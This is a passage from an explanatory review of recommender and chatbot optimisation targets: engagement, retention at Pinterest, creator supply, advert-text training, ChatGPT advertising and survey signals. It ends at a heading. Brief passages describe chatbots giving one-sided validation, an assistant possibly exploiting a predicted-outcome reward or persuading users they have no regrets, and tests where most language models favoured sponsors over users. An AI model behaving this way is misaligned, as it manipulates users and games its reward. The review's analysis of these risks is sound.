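Long use can also mean that a chatbot is helping. Vecchione and colleagues interviewed 18 adults in the United States who used general-purpose chatbots at least weekly for emotional support, and eight of them also kept diaries for four weeks. Most had started with practical tasks such as work or study and moved on to personal matters, often without noticing. Several had stopped therapy because of the cost, and others did not want to burden their friends. Participants valued having someone to turn to at any hour without fear of judgement, but they also described dependence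 and one-sided validation, and some kept using the chatbots despite knowing the risks.

Vecchione and colleagues argue that developers optimise these systems to deepen engagement. Interviews with users can't establish that, though they give other reasons why people stay. As in the model of impulsive and considered judgement, session length doesn't show whether something is valuable or merely hard to leave.

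### Sora and Vibes

In late 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed of entirely AI-generated video. Both said they wanted to encourage people to create, but OpenAI was much more specific about what its feed should favour.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said its Sora app would aim to "optimize for long-term user satisfaction" and help users achieve their long-term goals, according to Axios' *AI video's empty new world*. OpenAI's *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026) said the ranking would favour creativity and active participation over passive scrolling, and posts from people users were connected to over posts from strangers. Users could tell the feed what they were in the mood for, and parents could turn off personalisation for teenagers.

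The ranking used more familiar signals, including views, likes, comments, remixes, the author's follower count and, unless the user turned it off, the user's ChatGPT history. A remix, in which someone makes a new version of a video, is probably a better proxy for creativity than a view. OpenAI did not say how much weight each signal had, so outsiders could not tell whether the formula favoured creating over watching.

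Meta's *Introducing Vibes* (2025) described a feed that would make it easier to find creative inspiration and try out the company's video tools. It said the feed would become more personalised over time, but did not say which signals would be used and made no promise about passive scrolling. A Meta help page adds that, in some regions, the company can use a person's interactions with its AI products to personalise content and adverts.

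In both apps, people decided what to make and a ranking algorithm selected among the results. The audience therefore influenced the content less directly than in *Moloch's Bargain*, where its votes were used to train the generator. A company that runs both the feed and the generator can also intervene earlier. OpenAI could block a harmful video before it was made, whereas most platforms can act only after someone uploads one. OpenAI also reserved the right to remove low-quality posts made mainly as engagement bait.

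OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close Sora. The app shut on April 26, and OpenAI's *What to know about the Sora discontinuation* set September 24 as the end of outside developers' access to the model. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that Sora was using a lot of computing power when the company wanted to narrow its focus. A spokesperson gave Engadget similar reasons in *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026), and said the research team would work on simulating the physical world for robotics.

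At about the same time, in February 2026, Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app, according to eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone 'Vibes' App to Compete With OpenAI's Sora* (2026). Social Media Today reported that the test began in Brazil and Mexico and that Meta cited "strong early traction".

The reasons OpenAI gave for closing Sora concerned computing power and priorities, and Meta never published a target for Vibes that could be compared with OpenAI's, so we can't conclude that a feed designed for creativity lost to one designed for engagement. The closure does point to an economic difference from an ordinary feed. Each new video takes substantial computing power to make, so heavy use of a generator can be expensive for the company that runs it.

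### Training for well-being

Anderson and colleagues propose that chatbot providers offer at least one widely accessible mode designed for users' long-term well-being. Users would opt in, and the ordinary mode would remain for tasks such as coding and summarising. They would choose a role for the assistant: a concierge that does what they ask, a collaborator that thinks with them, or a coach that challenges them. The assistant would briefly explain any disagreement, and the user could always overrule it.

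Their example is a person who keeps asking for reassurance about someone's ambiguous romantic signals. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once. Given repeatedly for weeks, it can stop the person from facing the situation, but a rater who sees one answer at a time will never mark it down. The paper suggests three kinds of training signal that could, in rising order of cost:

1. Raters or models score each answer for features that psychologists link to well-being, such as helping the user tolerate uncertainty or see another person's point of view. Researchers would first have to check that these features predict better outcomes.
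2. A second model predicts from a partial conversation how things will turn out, and training uses its predictions to reward individual answers.
3. Developers follow people up and train the model to prefer whole conversations that ended in less regret or greater clarity.

The second option uses a technique called potential-based shaping. Suppose outcomes are scored from 0 to 1 and the predicted outcome starts at 0.5. It falls to 0.4 after the assistant's first answer and rises to 0.7 after the second, and the user later reports an outcome of 0.6. The first answer scores −0.1 and the second +0.3, and a final correction of −0.1 covers the gap between the last prediction and the real outcome. The total is 0.1, which is the real outcome minus the starting prediction. Since the assistant can't change the starting prediction, it can raise its total only by improving the real outcome. The predictions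 help identify which answers mattered during training, without changing the goal.

This works only if someone measures the real outcome. If developers use the last prediction instead of a follow-up, the predictor becomes another proxy whose errors the assistant can learn to exploit. Anderson and colleagues accept that follow-ups are hard to collect. Few people may answer, those who do may be unrepresentative, and the questions concern private matters. They suggest asking only volunteers, collecting as little data as possible, and using the answers for evaluation before using them for training.

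Critics could also object that a company should not decide what a good life is. The paper replies that users choose the mode, see the reasons for any pushback and can switch it off, but it concedes that defaults and labels would still steer people. An opt-in mode may also miss those who need it most, since someone who enjoys constant agreement has little reason to choose a coach.

Another objection is that developers could leave the training unchanged and add features such as role menus or reminders to take a break. Anderson and colleagues respond that such features would constantly conflict with a model trained to please. They do not test this claim or report training a well-being mode, so it remains unknown whether such a mode would improve people's lives or whether people would keep using it.

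A system that generates conversation also makes its own target harder to measure. A recommender trained on survey answers can change which posts a person sees before answering, but a chatbot can spend weeks discussing the decision that the survey will ask about. It could learn to persuade people that they have no regrets without helping them decide better. The follow-up would therefore need to include outcomes that the chatbot can't easily make sound better than they are, such as whether someone who wanted to finish a course finished it.

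## Are retention and revenue better targets than engagement?

Developers rarely learn how their users' lives turned out, but most companies track whether people come back and whether they pay. These figures look like better targets than clicks. A misleading headline may get a click from someone who then closes the app in annoyance and stays away for a week. Optimising for engagement would reward that headline, while optimising for retention (whether users return after a set period) would penalise it.

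Business metrics differ in how quickly the results arrive and in how they can work against users.

| Metric | What it measures | When the company sees it | When company and user interests part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Return visits | Whether a person uses the service again | After a day, a week or a month | The person returns out of habit or has no good alternative |
| Subscriptions | Whether a person starts or keeps a paid plan | At sign-up and at each renewal | The person forgets to cancel, or the company worsens the free version to sell the paid one |
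| Purchases | Whether a person buys something after a recommendation or advert | Minutes to weeks later, and only for the few who buy | A product that suits the buyer less well earns the company more |
| Advertising revenue | What advertisers pay for views, clicks or sales | Within hours | More adverts or longer sessions raise revenue without helping the user |
| Creator supply | How much people post | Weeks or months later, once creators react to a change in their audience | The platform shows people posts they don't want in order to keep the authors posting |

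Advertising revenue is quick to observe and closely related to engagement, though the two diverged when Pinterest tuned its advert ranking mainly for revenue. Retention is less closely related to engagement and much harder to optimise.

### Why retention is hard to optimise directly

Wang, Ryzner and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describe how Pinterest, an app for finding and saving images called pins, approached the problem. They start from the target they would ideally use:

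retention objective = expected value of Σₜ γᵗ Rₜ

Rₜ is 1 if the user returns and is active within a set time after recommendation t, and 0 otherwise. The discount γ is at most 1 and gives later returns less weight.

A system trained on retention would learn slowly. One visit can produce dozens of clicks but only one signal about retention, which is whether the user comes back, and the company may wait weeks to find out. By then the user has seen many pins, and the record doesn't show which of them mattered. The user may have come back because of a notification, or because they are planning a wedding. Interests also change, so behaviour that predicted return visits last year may no longer do so.

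Small changes in retention are also hard to tell from chance. If half of all users return in a given week, a standard rule of thumb says that an A/B test needs about 6,400 people in each group to reliably detect a 5% relative improvement. To detect a 0.1% improvement, the size of the gain Pinterest eventually reported, it needs about 16 million in each group. Adjusting for people's past behaviour reduces these numbers.

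Reinforcement learning can in principle optimise for delayed rewards, but Wang and colleagues found it hard to deploy because it needs a lot of interaction data, has to choose among an enormous number of pins, and depends on rewards that may suit one part of the app but not another. They instead looked for near-term behaviour that could stand in for retention.

### How Pinterest chose its proxies

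The team studied people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, and recorded what they did on a single "pivot day". About 4% of them were then active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks. The researchers wanted to know what distinguished the pivot days of that 4%.

They began with 174 measures of activity and combined them into about a thousand candidates. Raw counts are misleading because someone who scrolls past more pins will usually click more of them. They therefore divided each count by the number of pins shown and subtracted the person's usual rate. Someone who normally saves 1 pin in 100 but saved 4 in 100 on the pivot day would score +0.03.

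This correction reversed some of the results. When the team only ranked each person's activity against their own past, clicking on pins and browsing many categories briefly both predicted a change to regular use. After the correction, both predicted that this change was less likely. Saving pins, exploring from one pin to related pins, and engaging deeply with several categories still predicted a change to regular use.

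The predictions were imprecise. Given one person who became a regular user and one who did not, the team's model would correctly identify the regular user 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Records of individual sessions fitted the same pattern. People who had just opened and saved a pin in the home feed had 7.8 further feed views on average, compared with 4.45 for people who had only arrived there. People whose sessions lasted more than five minutes also came back about 2.2 hours sooner than those with shorter sessions. Wang and colleagues infer from this that deeper actions lead to longer sessions, which lead to quicker returns and, in turn, better retention.

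They acknowledge that this evidence is observational. A person planning a wedding saves many pins and returns often because of the wedding, so showing other people more pins worth saving may not make them return more often. The chain also includes session length, which, in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, can rise either because content is more valuable or because users find it harder to stop.

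### From proxies to rewards

Wang and colleagues turned their findings into three families of "downstream rewards", which credit a recommendation for what the user does afterwards.

The reward for deeper sessions adds up valuable actions, such as saves, downloads and screenshots, that follow a recommendation in the same session:

reward = Σᵢ γⁱ⁻¹ rᵢ

Here rᵢ is the value of the user's i-th action after the recommendation, and γ now discounts later actions. If γ is 0.9, and the user saves a pin at step 2 and downloads one at step 4, each with a value of 1, the reward is 0.9 + 0.729, or about 1.63. A pin can receive this reward even if the user never saves that pin.

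The system penalised pins that people opened and abandoned almost at once. These brief looks were about as common as saves, so the system had plenty of examples. On the home feed, a brief look counted against a pin only if no valuable action followed.

The remaining reward encourages exploration. Pinterest represents each user's interests as clusters of similar pins, and a pin counts as new if it is sufficiently unlike every cluster. The reward is 1 if the user engages with a new pin and 0 otherwise.

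The training is ordinary supervised learning. Software calculates the reward for each pin shown from what the user did for the rest of that day. The ranking model learns to predict the deeper-session and negative rewards alongside likes, clicks and saves, and the usual weighted sum combines all the predictions. An automated search outside the model sets the weights in that sum, and the engineers choose settings that improve retention without lowering immediate engagement. For exploration, they instead double the weight of training examples in which someone engaged with a new pin.

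### What the rewards changed

Pinterest tested each reward on the home feed with 1.5% of traffic for three to four weeks. The main outcome was the number of "successful sessions", which are visits with at least one action such as searching, saving a pin or opening one.

| Reward | Successful sessions, core users | Successful sessions, other users | Time spent, core users | Time spent, other users |
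|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deeper sessions | +0.24% | +0.48% | +0.09% | +0.10% |
| Negative reward | +0.16% | +0.16% | +0.46% | +0.24% |
| Exploration | +0.10% | +0.10% | +0.16% | +0.11% |

The deeper-session reward also raised weekly active users by 0.1%, and the same approach in notifications raised them by 0.11%. The exploration reward broadened what people looked at, raising the share of weekly users who engaged with two or more kinds of interest by 0.18%.

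The team first applied the negative reward to every abandoned look of less than one second, and the home feed's overall figures improved. But longer measurement showed that the home feed was drawing activity away from other parts of the app, and that retention and engagement were falling among people outside the core group. For these people, looks longer than about half a second tended to lead to further activity, so the penalty was making the feed less likely to show pins they found useful. When the team lowered their threshold to half a second, the month-long test showed gains for both groups, and people hid and reported fewer pins.

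In that case, tracking retention revealed a mistake that the home feed's own metrics did not show. The gains are weaker evidence about retention than the paper's title suggests. A session counts as successful if the user opens a single pin, so the main outcome is still a form of engagement, although Wang and colleagues report that it correlates with weekly use. A month is also too short to show whether people stay for a year, and the team did not report asking users whether their visits had become more worthwhile.

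*Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) uses another proxy, rewarding recommendations that lead people to save something and later return to it. It reports better long-term retention in an experiment on 24 million users. Returning to a saved recipe is probably better evidence of value than a long session, because the person deliberately chose it twice. Other teams have used survey answers about whether people intend to return.

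### Keeping creators posting

People will not keep returning to a feed that runs out of new posts, so platforms also need creators to keep producing. *Unveiling User Satisfaction and Creator Productivity Trade-Offs in Recommendation Platforms* (Yao, Liao and colleagues, 2024) shows that keeping creators productive can conflict with giving users what they like best.

In their model, each creator has a fixed speciality and decides only how often to post. More posts win more of the audience but cost more effort. Take a simple case with two creators and two users, each of whom prefers a different creator. Let p be the chance that the platform shows a user something by their preferred creator when both post equally often, and let c be the cost of a post. Each creator then posts

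x = 2p(1 − p)/c

times. If c is 0.01, creators make 50 posts each when matching is random (p = 0.5), but only 18 when it is 90% accurate. An extra post pays off only if it can attract users who might have gone to the other creator. Accurate matching leaves few of those, so each creator can work less and keep the same audience.

Users may prefer 18 posts they like to 50 that they mostly don't. Yao and colleagues let the platform decide how much weight to give the volume of content relative to users' satisfaction. They propose adding more randomness to some users' recommendations than to others' to maximise the weighted total of the two.

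The cited experiments are stronger evidence for the link between audience and output than for the specific effect of accuracy. On one leading video platform, creators whose work received extra exposure made more videos without losing quality. On another, ranking by popularity increased viewing but could reduce production.

A platform can also motivate creators by showing their work to people who have no interest in it. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* (Chen, Li and Preuss, 2025) models an ad-funded monopoly that does this to increase profit. In the model, the extra attention leads popular creators to work harder, which improves the feed for their many fans, who then tolerate more adverts. People with rarer interests see fewer adverts but more irrelevant posts.

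Paying creators can eliminate irrelevant posts if a minute of attention earns the platform more from an advert than it is worth to a creator. The platform then does better to show the advert and pay the creator. If the advert earns less than the attention is worth to the creator, some irrelevant posts remain even when the platform can pay creators.

### Training adverts on clicks

Sales are an appealing target because people are spending money, but purchases are so rare that companies often train on clicks instead. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) used clicks to train a language model that rewrites advertisers' text. An advertiser enters a draft, the model suggests variations, and the advertiser chooses which to run.

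Meta already had records of adverts that ran with several texts but the same image and audience. The researchers paired texts from the same advert, marked the one with the higher click-through rate (clicks divided by views) as better, and trained a reward model to predict which text would win. They then trained the writing model, AdLlama, to maximise

predicted appeal − β × (drift from the original model) − α × (length)

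The drift penalty keeps the writing close to the original model's. The researchers added the length penalty because the model otherwise tended to write adverts that were too long.

In early 2024, Meta randomly gave 34,849 advertisers in the United States either AdLlama or a model trained only to imitate good adverts. Over ten weeks, AdLlama raised the click-through rate from about 3.1% to 3.3%, a relative gain of 6.7%. The reported standard error implies a 95% range of roughly 0.7% to 13%, so the gain is probably real but its size is uncertain. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more variations. Since Meta's delivery system shows the best-performing variations more often, some of the extra clicks may have come from having more variations to choose from.

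The clicks came from real people, whereas the shoppers in *Moloch's Bargain* were simulated. But the experiment did not measure whether people bought anything, whether they were glad they had clicked, or whether the adverts became less accurate. Jiang and colleagues call the result a substantial improvement in advertisers' return on investment, which assumes that the additional clicks were worth about as much as the others. The click-through rate would also have risen if AdLlama had learned to arouse curiosity in people with no intention of buying.

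### Advertising in AI assistants

In January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT for adults in the United States on its free and cheapest paid plans. In *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026), it promised that adverts would not influence answers, that it would not optimise for time spent, and that it would put trust and user experience before revenue. By the end of August, adverts were earning money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). Axios' *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026) reported that the company's goal is $100 billion by 2030.

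ChatGPT's adverts have a separate target. OpenAI's help page for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT*, says the system selects adverts by expected relevance and outcomes, and aims to maximise value for both advertisers and users. It uses a relevance-weighted second-price auction. In the standard version, the system multiplies each bid by a relevance score, the highest result wins, and the winner pays just enough to stay ahead. If one advertiser bids $5 with a relevance of 0.4 and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.8, the results are 2.0 and 2.4, so the lower bidder wins and pays $2.50. Advertisers can ask the system to aim for views, clicks or "conversions" such as purchases. In most campaigns, they now pay by the click or aim for an outcome.

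EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) describes how OpenAI separates the revenue target from the assistant's. One language model reads the conversation and suggests adverts, an auction tool chooses among them and sets the price, and the chosen advert appears below the answer. The advertising models and code are separate from those that write the reply.

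Anthropic's *Claude is a space to think* argues that even adverts kept separate from a model's answers give a company reason to increase how long people spend and how often they return, although the most useful conversation may be a short one. Anthropic sells subscriptions and business contracts, so it benefits if people accept this argument. Even so, keeping advertisers' data out of the answering model doesn't stop managers from preferring a version that people use for longer. OpenAI has promised not to optimise for time spent, which addresses this directly, but outsiders could not check that without access to its training and launch decisions. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *OpenAI's New Business Model* also warns that users could not tell whether a model trained to earn advertising revenue was putting accuracy before profit.

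Without that separation, chatbots can favour sponsors over users. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested 23 language models in situations where the interests of the two conflicted, and most of the models favoured the company in many cases. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the tests and found that, on ten open models, a short request for a neutral comparison table cut sponsored recommendations from 46.9% to 1.0%. However, few people will know to ask for one, and the researchers specifically note that doing so does not solve the problem of harmful sponsored products.

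Some designs deliberately put the advert into the answer. *LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (2026) proposes auctioning interventions in a model that make a brand more prominent in its output. The auction optimises for users' benefit as well as revenue, so an intervention that spoils the answer costs more or isn't sold. This protects users only to the extent that the auction measures their benefit accurately. OpenAI has kept sponsored content outside ChatGPT's own answers, but its *Reimagining advertising with AI* describes a test, begun in September 2026, of business-sponsored agents that people can talk to after clicking an advert.

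Advertising can also help users who would not pay. In the economic model in *Monetizing Intelligence* (2026), advertising can make it profitable to offer them a good service when they would get nothing useful from a company that relied on subscriptions alone. A cap on adverts would reduce commercial influence but could also end that service.

### Does long-run profit align a company with its users?

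Defenders of business targets often argue that a company with a long enough view has to serve its users, because dissatisfied people leave. This argument has some merit. Pinterest learned that its first negative reward was hurting some people when they began using the app less. In the model of impulsive and considered judgement, a platform that makes its content too hard to put down eventually loses the user. An assistant that recommends poor products for money also risks its reputation for every other kind of advice.

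The threat that users will leave only stops a company from making its service worse than the alternative. In the model by Chen, Li and Preuss, viewers can stop watching whenever the feed is not worth their time, yet a monopoly platform still induces them to spend too long on it. The platform improves content when doing so lets it show more adverts, but those adverts and irrelevant posts cancel much of the benefit to viewers.

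Competition can give users a larger share. In the earlier table of moreishness, a platform with no rivals would choose a level of about 0.83, where a visit is worth nothing to the user. If a rival offered visits worth 4, the platform would have to lower its level to 0.5 to match. But if users who switched lost contacts and history worth 2 per visit, the platform could stay at 0.75 and offer visits worth only 2. Lock-in therefore weakens the argument even where rivals exist.

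The argument also assumes that people leave when a service is bad for them. *Recommendation and Temptation* (2024) models users who choose between a feed and an alternative based on both enrichment, meaning what they genuinely want, and temptation. If the two count equally, a feed with an enrichment of 1 and a temptation of 5 beats an evening class with an enrichment of 4 and a temptation of 1. If the platform changes the feed to an enrichment of 3 and a temptation of 1, the user chooses the class instead. The change makes the feed more enriching and the user better off, but it lowers the platform's retention.

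Evidence is mixed on whether people return to services that make them worse off. Chen, Li and Preuss cite an experiment by Allcott and colleagues in which people who disconnected from social media reported higher well-being, which suggests that at least some had been returning against their own interests. A later experiment by Collis and Eggers found no effect from reducing use, but its participants spent more time on other apps, such as instant messaging, which may also have made them worse off.

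## Can surveys and quality ratings serve as targets?

A return visit doesn't show whether a person is glad they came back. A platform can survey people, or it can have someone rate the content it shows them. Surveys collect stated preferences, which differ from person to person. Quality ratings give each item a single score for everyone, based on qualities such as how informative it is or how much it resembles spam.

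### From an answer to a ranking signal

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how Facebook turns survey answers into a signal for ranking short videos:

1. Each day, the platform picks viewing sessions at random and asks, "To what extent does this video match your interests?" People answer on a scale from 1 to 5.
2. Engineers convert the answers to yes or no and weight them to correct for differences in who saw the survey and who replied.
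3. They train a small model to predict the answer. Its inputs include the main ranking model's existing predictions about what the user will do.
4. The small model estimates the probability of a "yes" for each candidate video, and this estimate becomes another term in the ranking formula.

Very few people see the survey, but the model can predict how everyone would answer it. The researcher Jonathan Stray pointed out that predicting survey answers takes the same technology as predicting clicks (interview with Hendrix, 2024, in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*). *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar system at TikTok.

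Facebook previously used rules about behaviour to infer what interested people. When those rules marked a video as a match, users agreed 48.3% of the time. The survey model raised that to 63.2%. In an A/B test with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, low ratings fell by 6.84% and total engagement rose by 5.2%. The better ratings show that the system followed its new target, but not that the target is a good one, because the same survey supplied both the training data and the test.

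### Too few answers, and from whom?

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video platform, shows its survey on about 0.5% of video views, and people answer fewer than 2% of those surveys, so at most one view in 10,000 produces an answer. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) found that a model trained on both these answers and users' behaviour tends to ignore the survey.

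A small set of parameters is reserved for the survey, and training on behaviour cannot change them. The main ranking model can use their output, and an extra training term trains that model to score videos that people called satisfying above those they did not. In seven-day tests in two parts of the app, the measure of satisfied answers rose by 0.9% and 0.5%, and watch time rose by about half a percent in each.

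The people who answer may also differ from those who don't, a problem known as non-response bias. Suppose a platform surveys 500 keen users and 500 reluctant ones about a video. Ten percent of the keen users reply, and 80% of their answers are positive. Only 2% of the reluctant users reply, and 40% of their answers are positive. The platform receives 60 answers, and 44 of them (73%) are positive. If the people who replied are typical of their groups, the true figure for all 1,000 users is 60%.

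TikTok's correction uses a second model to predict how likely each person is to answer, and divides by that probability. Each keen user's answer then counts as 10 and each reluctant user's answer as 50:

(40 × 10 + 4 × 50) / (50 × 10 + 10 × 50) = 600 / 1,000 = 60%

Given one disliked video and one that wasn't, Yu and colleagues' model would pick out the disliked one about 77% of the time with this correction, up from 74% without it. After TikTok launched the full survey system, user reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

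The method assumes that reluctant people who do answer resemble those who don't. It also gives a few answers a lot of weight. In the example, one careless reply from a reluctant user would move the estimate by five percentage points, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not solved the problem of random answers. A survey's timing can also exclude opinions. Kuaishou's survey appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so it misses opinions about videos that people reject immediately.

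### What platform staff agreed in 2024

Cunningham and colleagues' paper on non-engagement signals came out of a one-day workshop. The 18 participants included staff from seven large platforms, former employees of an eighth, and outside researchers. They discussed 20 draft propositions, and the authors then looked for public evidence on each.

Five of the seven platforms were already predicting survey answers. One reported that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with the real answers, so they explained only about 4% of the variation. Several had found that how well the same model worked depended on the subject, for example whether it was cats or politics. The Knight-Georgetown Institute says in a commentary that surveys can annoy users and that many platforms use them to gauge general sentiment but not to rank the feed.

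The wording of the question also affected the answers. Participants had often seen answers differ significantly depending on whether users were asked if a post made them angry or if it would make other people angry. Most answers on five-point scales were fours and fives, so asking whether a post was "worth your time" did little to separate good posts from excellent ones. YouTube tried to spread the answers out with a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

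Participants generally believed that giving weight to quality ratings improved long-term retention. Facebook tested this by removing some quality terms, including those that penalised clickbait, from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, this group saw about 0.4% more posts than everyone else, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube reduced the ranking of "trashy" and tabloid-style videos, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group. In both cases, an A/B test of a week or two would have favoured the wrong choice. Ravi Iyer, who used to work at Meta, told Hendrix that it is hard to persuade colleagues to accept worse figures now for a benefit that takes two years to appear.

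The evidence on surveys was weaker. Several platforms said that at least one of their survey models correlated with long-term retention, but others did not, and Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence. Surveys about the whole experience were even harder to use, because most ranking changes were too small to affect them measurably. In 2018, Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a major change to its ranking and found no difference in general well-being between people who had the change and people who had gone six months without it.

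Also in 2024, Pinterest worked with the University of California, Berkeley, and the Integrity Institute on a *Field Guide to Non-Engagement Signals*. According to Search Engine Land's *Pinterest shares algorithm insights as it shifts focus to non-engagement signals*, the guide covered emotional well-being, retention and the use of generative AI to label quality, and aimed to inform platforms' decisions without telling them what to do. Social Media Today reported that the guide also warned that labelling content by hand takes a lot of work. In December 2025, Pinterest wrote that it had turned to user surveys because it was hard to write guidelines for "high quality" content without knowing what the average user meant by the term.

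### Asking people whether they will come back

Meta researchers have since published evidence that links one survey question to return visits. In *Retentive Relevance*, a paper for the 2026 ICWSM conference on social media, Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues asked people how likely they were to return to the platform "to view more posts like this". They compared this question with two others, on whether the video matched the person's interests and whether it had been worth their time.

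Each question went to a separate sample in 18 countries between December 2024 and January 2025. The surveys appeared at random, including after videos people had skipped, and the researchers weighted the answers to correct for non-response. They tried to predict whether each person would return and watch videos the next day. The baseline model used 28 days of past engagement, activity on the day of the survey, the person's reaction to the video, and other details about the person and the content.

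| Information used | Answers collected | Correct predictions, everyone | Correct predictions, people with little past activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline, no survey | – | 78.0% | 73.0% |
| Baseline + likelihood of return | 63,708 | 83.0% | 76.0% |
| Baseline + worth your time | 76,263 | 78.0% | 73.2% |
| Baseline + match with interests | 58,872 | 78.2% | 73.1% |

Only the question about returning produced a significant improvement. For people with little past activity, an answer of "very likely" raised the predicted chance of return by 8.3 percentage points, more than any like, share or comment did.

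However, this test compares people, whereas a ranking model has to compare videos for the same person. Someone who opens the app every evening might answer "very likely" after any video. The baseline's record of past activity accounts for some of this habit, but probably not all. Facebook's experience with Reels also shows that a question can be useful for ranking even if it doesn't help predict who will return. Questions about interests added almost nothing in Bakhshi and colleagues' test, yet Meta reported that using predicted answers to such questions in Reels ranking improved retention.

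To use the new question in a live feed, Bakhshi and colleagues trained a simple model to predict the answers. They counted "likely" and "very likely" as positive, counted the two "unlikely" options as negative, and left out neutral answers because including them made the model less accurate. If p is the predicted probability of a positive answer, the ranking score changes by

+α if p > 0.76

−β × (0.38 − p) if p < 0.38

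0 otherwise

The engineers can tune α and β. They set the upper threshold so that 80% of the model's positive predictions would be right, and the lower threshold so that 60% of its negative predictions would be right. They therefore accepted that about 40% of demotions would be mistaken.

The survey is worth running because its answers overlapped very little with any single engagement signal. But the live model has to infer those answers largely from people's behaviour, so it probably captures only part of the information in them.

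Over 14 days, an A/B test produced these changes:

| Measure | Change | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions per user | +0.030% | ±0.026 |
| Like rate | +0.169% | ±0.100 |
| Skip rate | −0.188% | ±0.085 |
| Reported content | −1.36% | ±0.11 |
| Negative feedback | −1.527% | ±0.095 |
| "Not interested" feedback | −2.6% | ±1.3 |

The paper labels the changes as both percentages and percentage points. Percentages make more sense because sessions per user is a count. People complained noticeably less, while the gain in sessions was tiny and could have been as small as 0.004%. The paper lists only statistically significant changes. Bakhshi and colleagues didn't test live feeds that used the other two questions, so the paper doesn't show that likelihood of return is the best of the three targets. They also caution that a 14-day test can't establish long-run value to users.

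Asking people whether they expect to return also has the main weakness of retention as a target. A person may expect to come back for more videos of a kind they wish they watched less. Asking whether they want to come back might produce a different answer.

Engagement rose along with the survey measures at Facebook and Kuaishou, and some forms of engagement rose in this test. These results don't show that surveys and engagement rarely conflict, because companies are more likely to launch a survey signal, and to publish the result, when engagement has not suffered.

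A longer, independent experiment would help. Stray and Hadfield announced one in March 2023 in *Platforms Can Optimize for Metrics Beyond Engagement*, after two years of developing it with Meta employees, other academics and advocacy groups. It would use volunteers' feedback to adjust their own Facebook feeds over several months. As of December 2026, the researchers do not appear to have published any results.

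### Judging the content itself

Many platforms also score content without asking the person who sees it. Google pays raters to assess search results against written guidelines, and LinkedIn predicts whether a post shares "knowledge and advice". Some companies train a model on human ratings and use it to label the rest of their content. Language models now make it much cheaper to apply a detailed definition of quality to a whole catalogue.

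Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Content Depth Matters in Short-Video Recommendation*, used one to measure how deeply a video develops its subject. Their scale has seven levels:

| Level | What the video mainly does |
|---|---|
| 0 | Amuses, impresses or stirs emotion |
| 1 | States an opinion or fact without explaining it |
| 2 | Explains a single idea |
| 3 | Shows how to do something |
| 4 | Explains causes or mechanisms |
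| 5 | Weighs evidence or competing explanations |
| 6 | Develops a principle that applies elsewhere |

Five people with backgrounds in computer science and psychology independently rated a sample of videos, then re-rated the ones they had substantially disagreed on. The researchers compared six language models' ratings with the median human rating for each video. They chose Qwen3.7-Max, which matched the median exactly 78% of the time, and used it to rate about 150,000 videos from their captions, category labels and transcripts.

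Deng and colleagues next trained 13 recommenders from the research literature on a week of interactions by 10,000 users. Each recommender picked 20 videos for each user. The researchers had held back the user's other interactions from training, and they measured engagement by how many of those videos appeared among the 20. On the full dataset, the recommenders found between 1.6% and 2.7% of the held-back videos, compared with 0.02% for random selection. Their picks averaged between 0.40 and 0.46 for depth on the scale from 0 to 6, compared with 0.40 for random picks.

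These figures do not support Deng and colleagues' conclusion that recommenders favour shallow videos. All 13 recommenders scored slightly above random for depth on the full dataset, and only four scored below random on a smaller version. The recommenders became far better at predicting engagement, but depth still had almost no effect on what they recommended. Their recommendations were shallow mainly because most videos in the dataset were shallow.

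Random selection is also not a neutral standard here, because the dataset contains videos that people encountered on a real platform, whose ranking had probably influenced which videos they saw. The text-based ratings make the catalogue look shallower, since videos without a usable transcript count as zero.

### Who decides what quality means?

Depth is only one definition of quality. Dance, comedy and beauty videos were most common at the bottom of the scale, and finance, military and history videos at the top. A superb dance performance would score 0, and a confident but false account of how markets work could score 4 because the criteria do not include accuracy. Agreement between raters shows that people can apply the scale consistently, but researchers would have to study viewers to learn whether deeper videos are better for them.

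Surveys have a similar problem. Li and colleagues supported the validity of Kuaishou's survey by showing that "satisfied" answers went with more positive behaviour than usual and "dissatisfied" answers with less. But the survey was needed because behaviour is an unreliable guide to satisfaction, so if its answers agreed perfectly with behaviour, they would add no information.

The company chooses the survey question that users answer. Facebook once asked whether posts were "good for the world", and former employees have said it chose that wording because the answers tracked other measures of misinformation. Cunningham and colleagues point out that a platform can try different wordings until it finds an innocuous question that justifies a controversial decision to demote something. It can then present the decision as what users wanted. Ranking by engagement is also a choice about what to promote,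 as Iyer argued in his interview with Hendrix, so avoiding surveys does not make a feed neutral.

### Can creators game the ratings?

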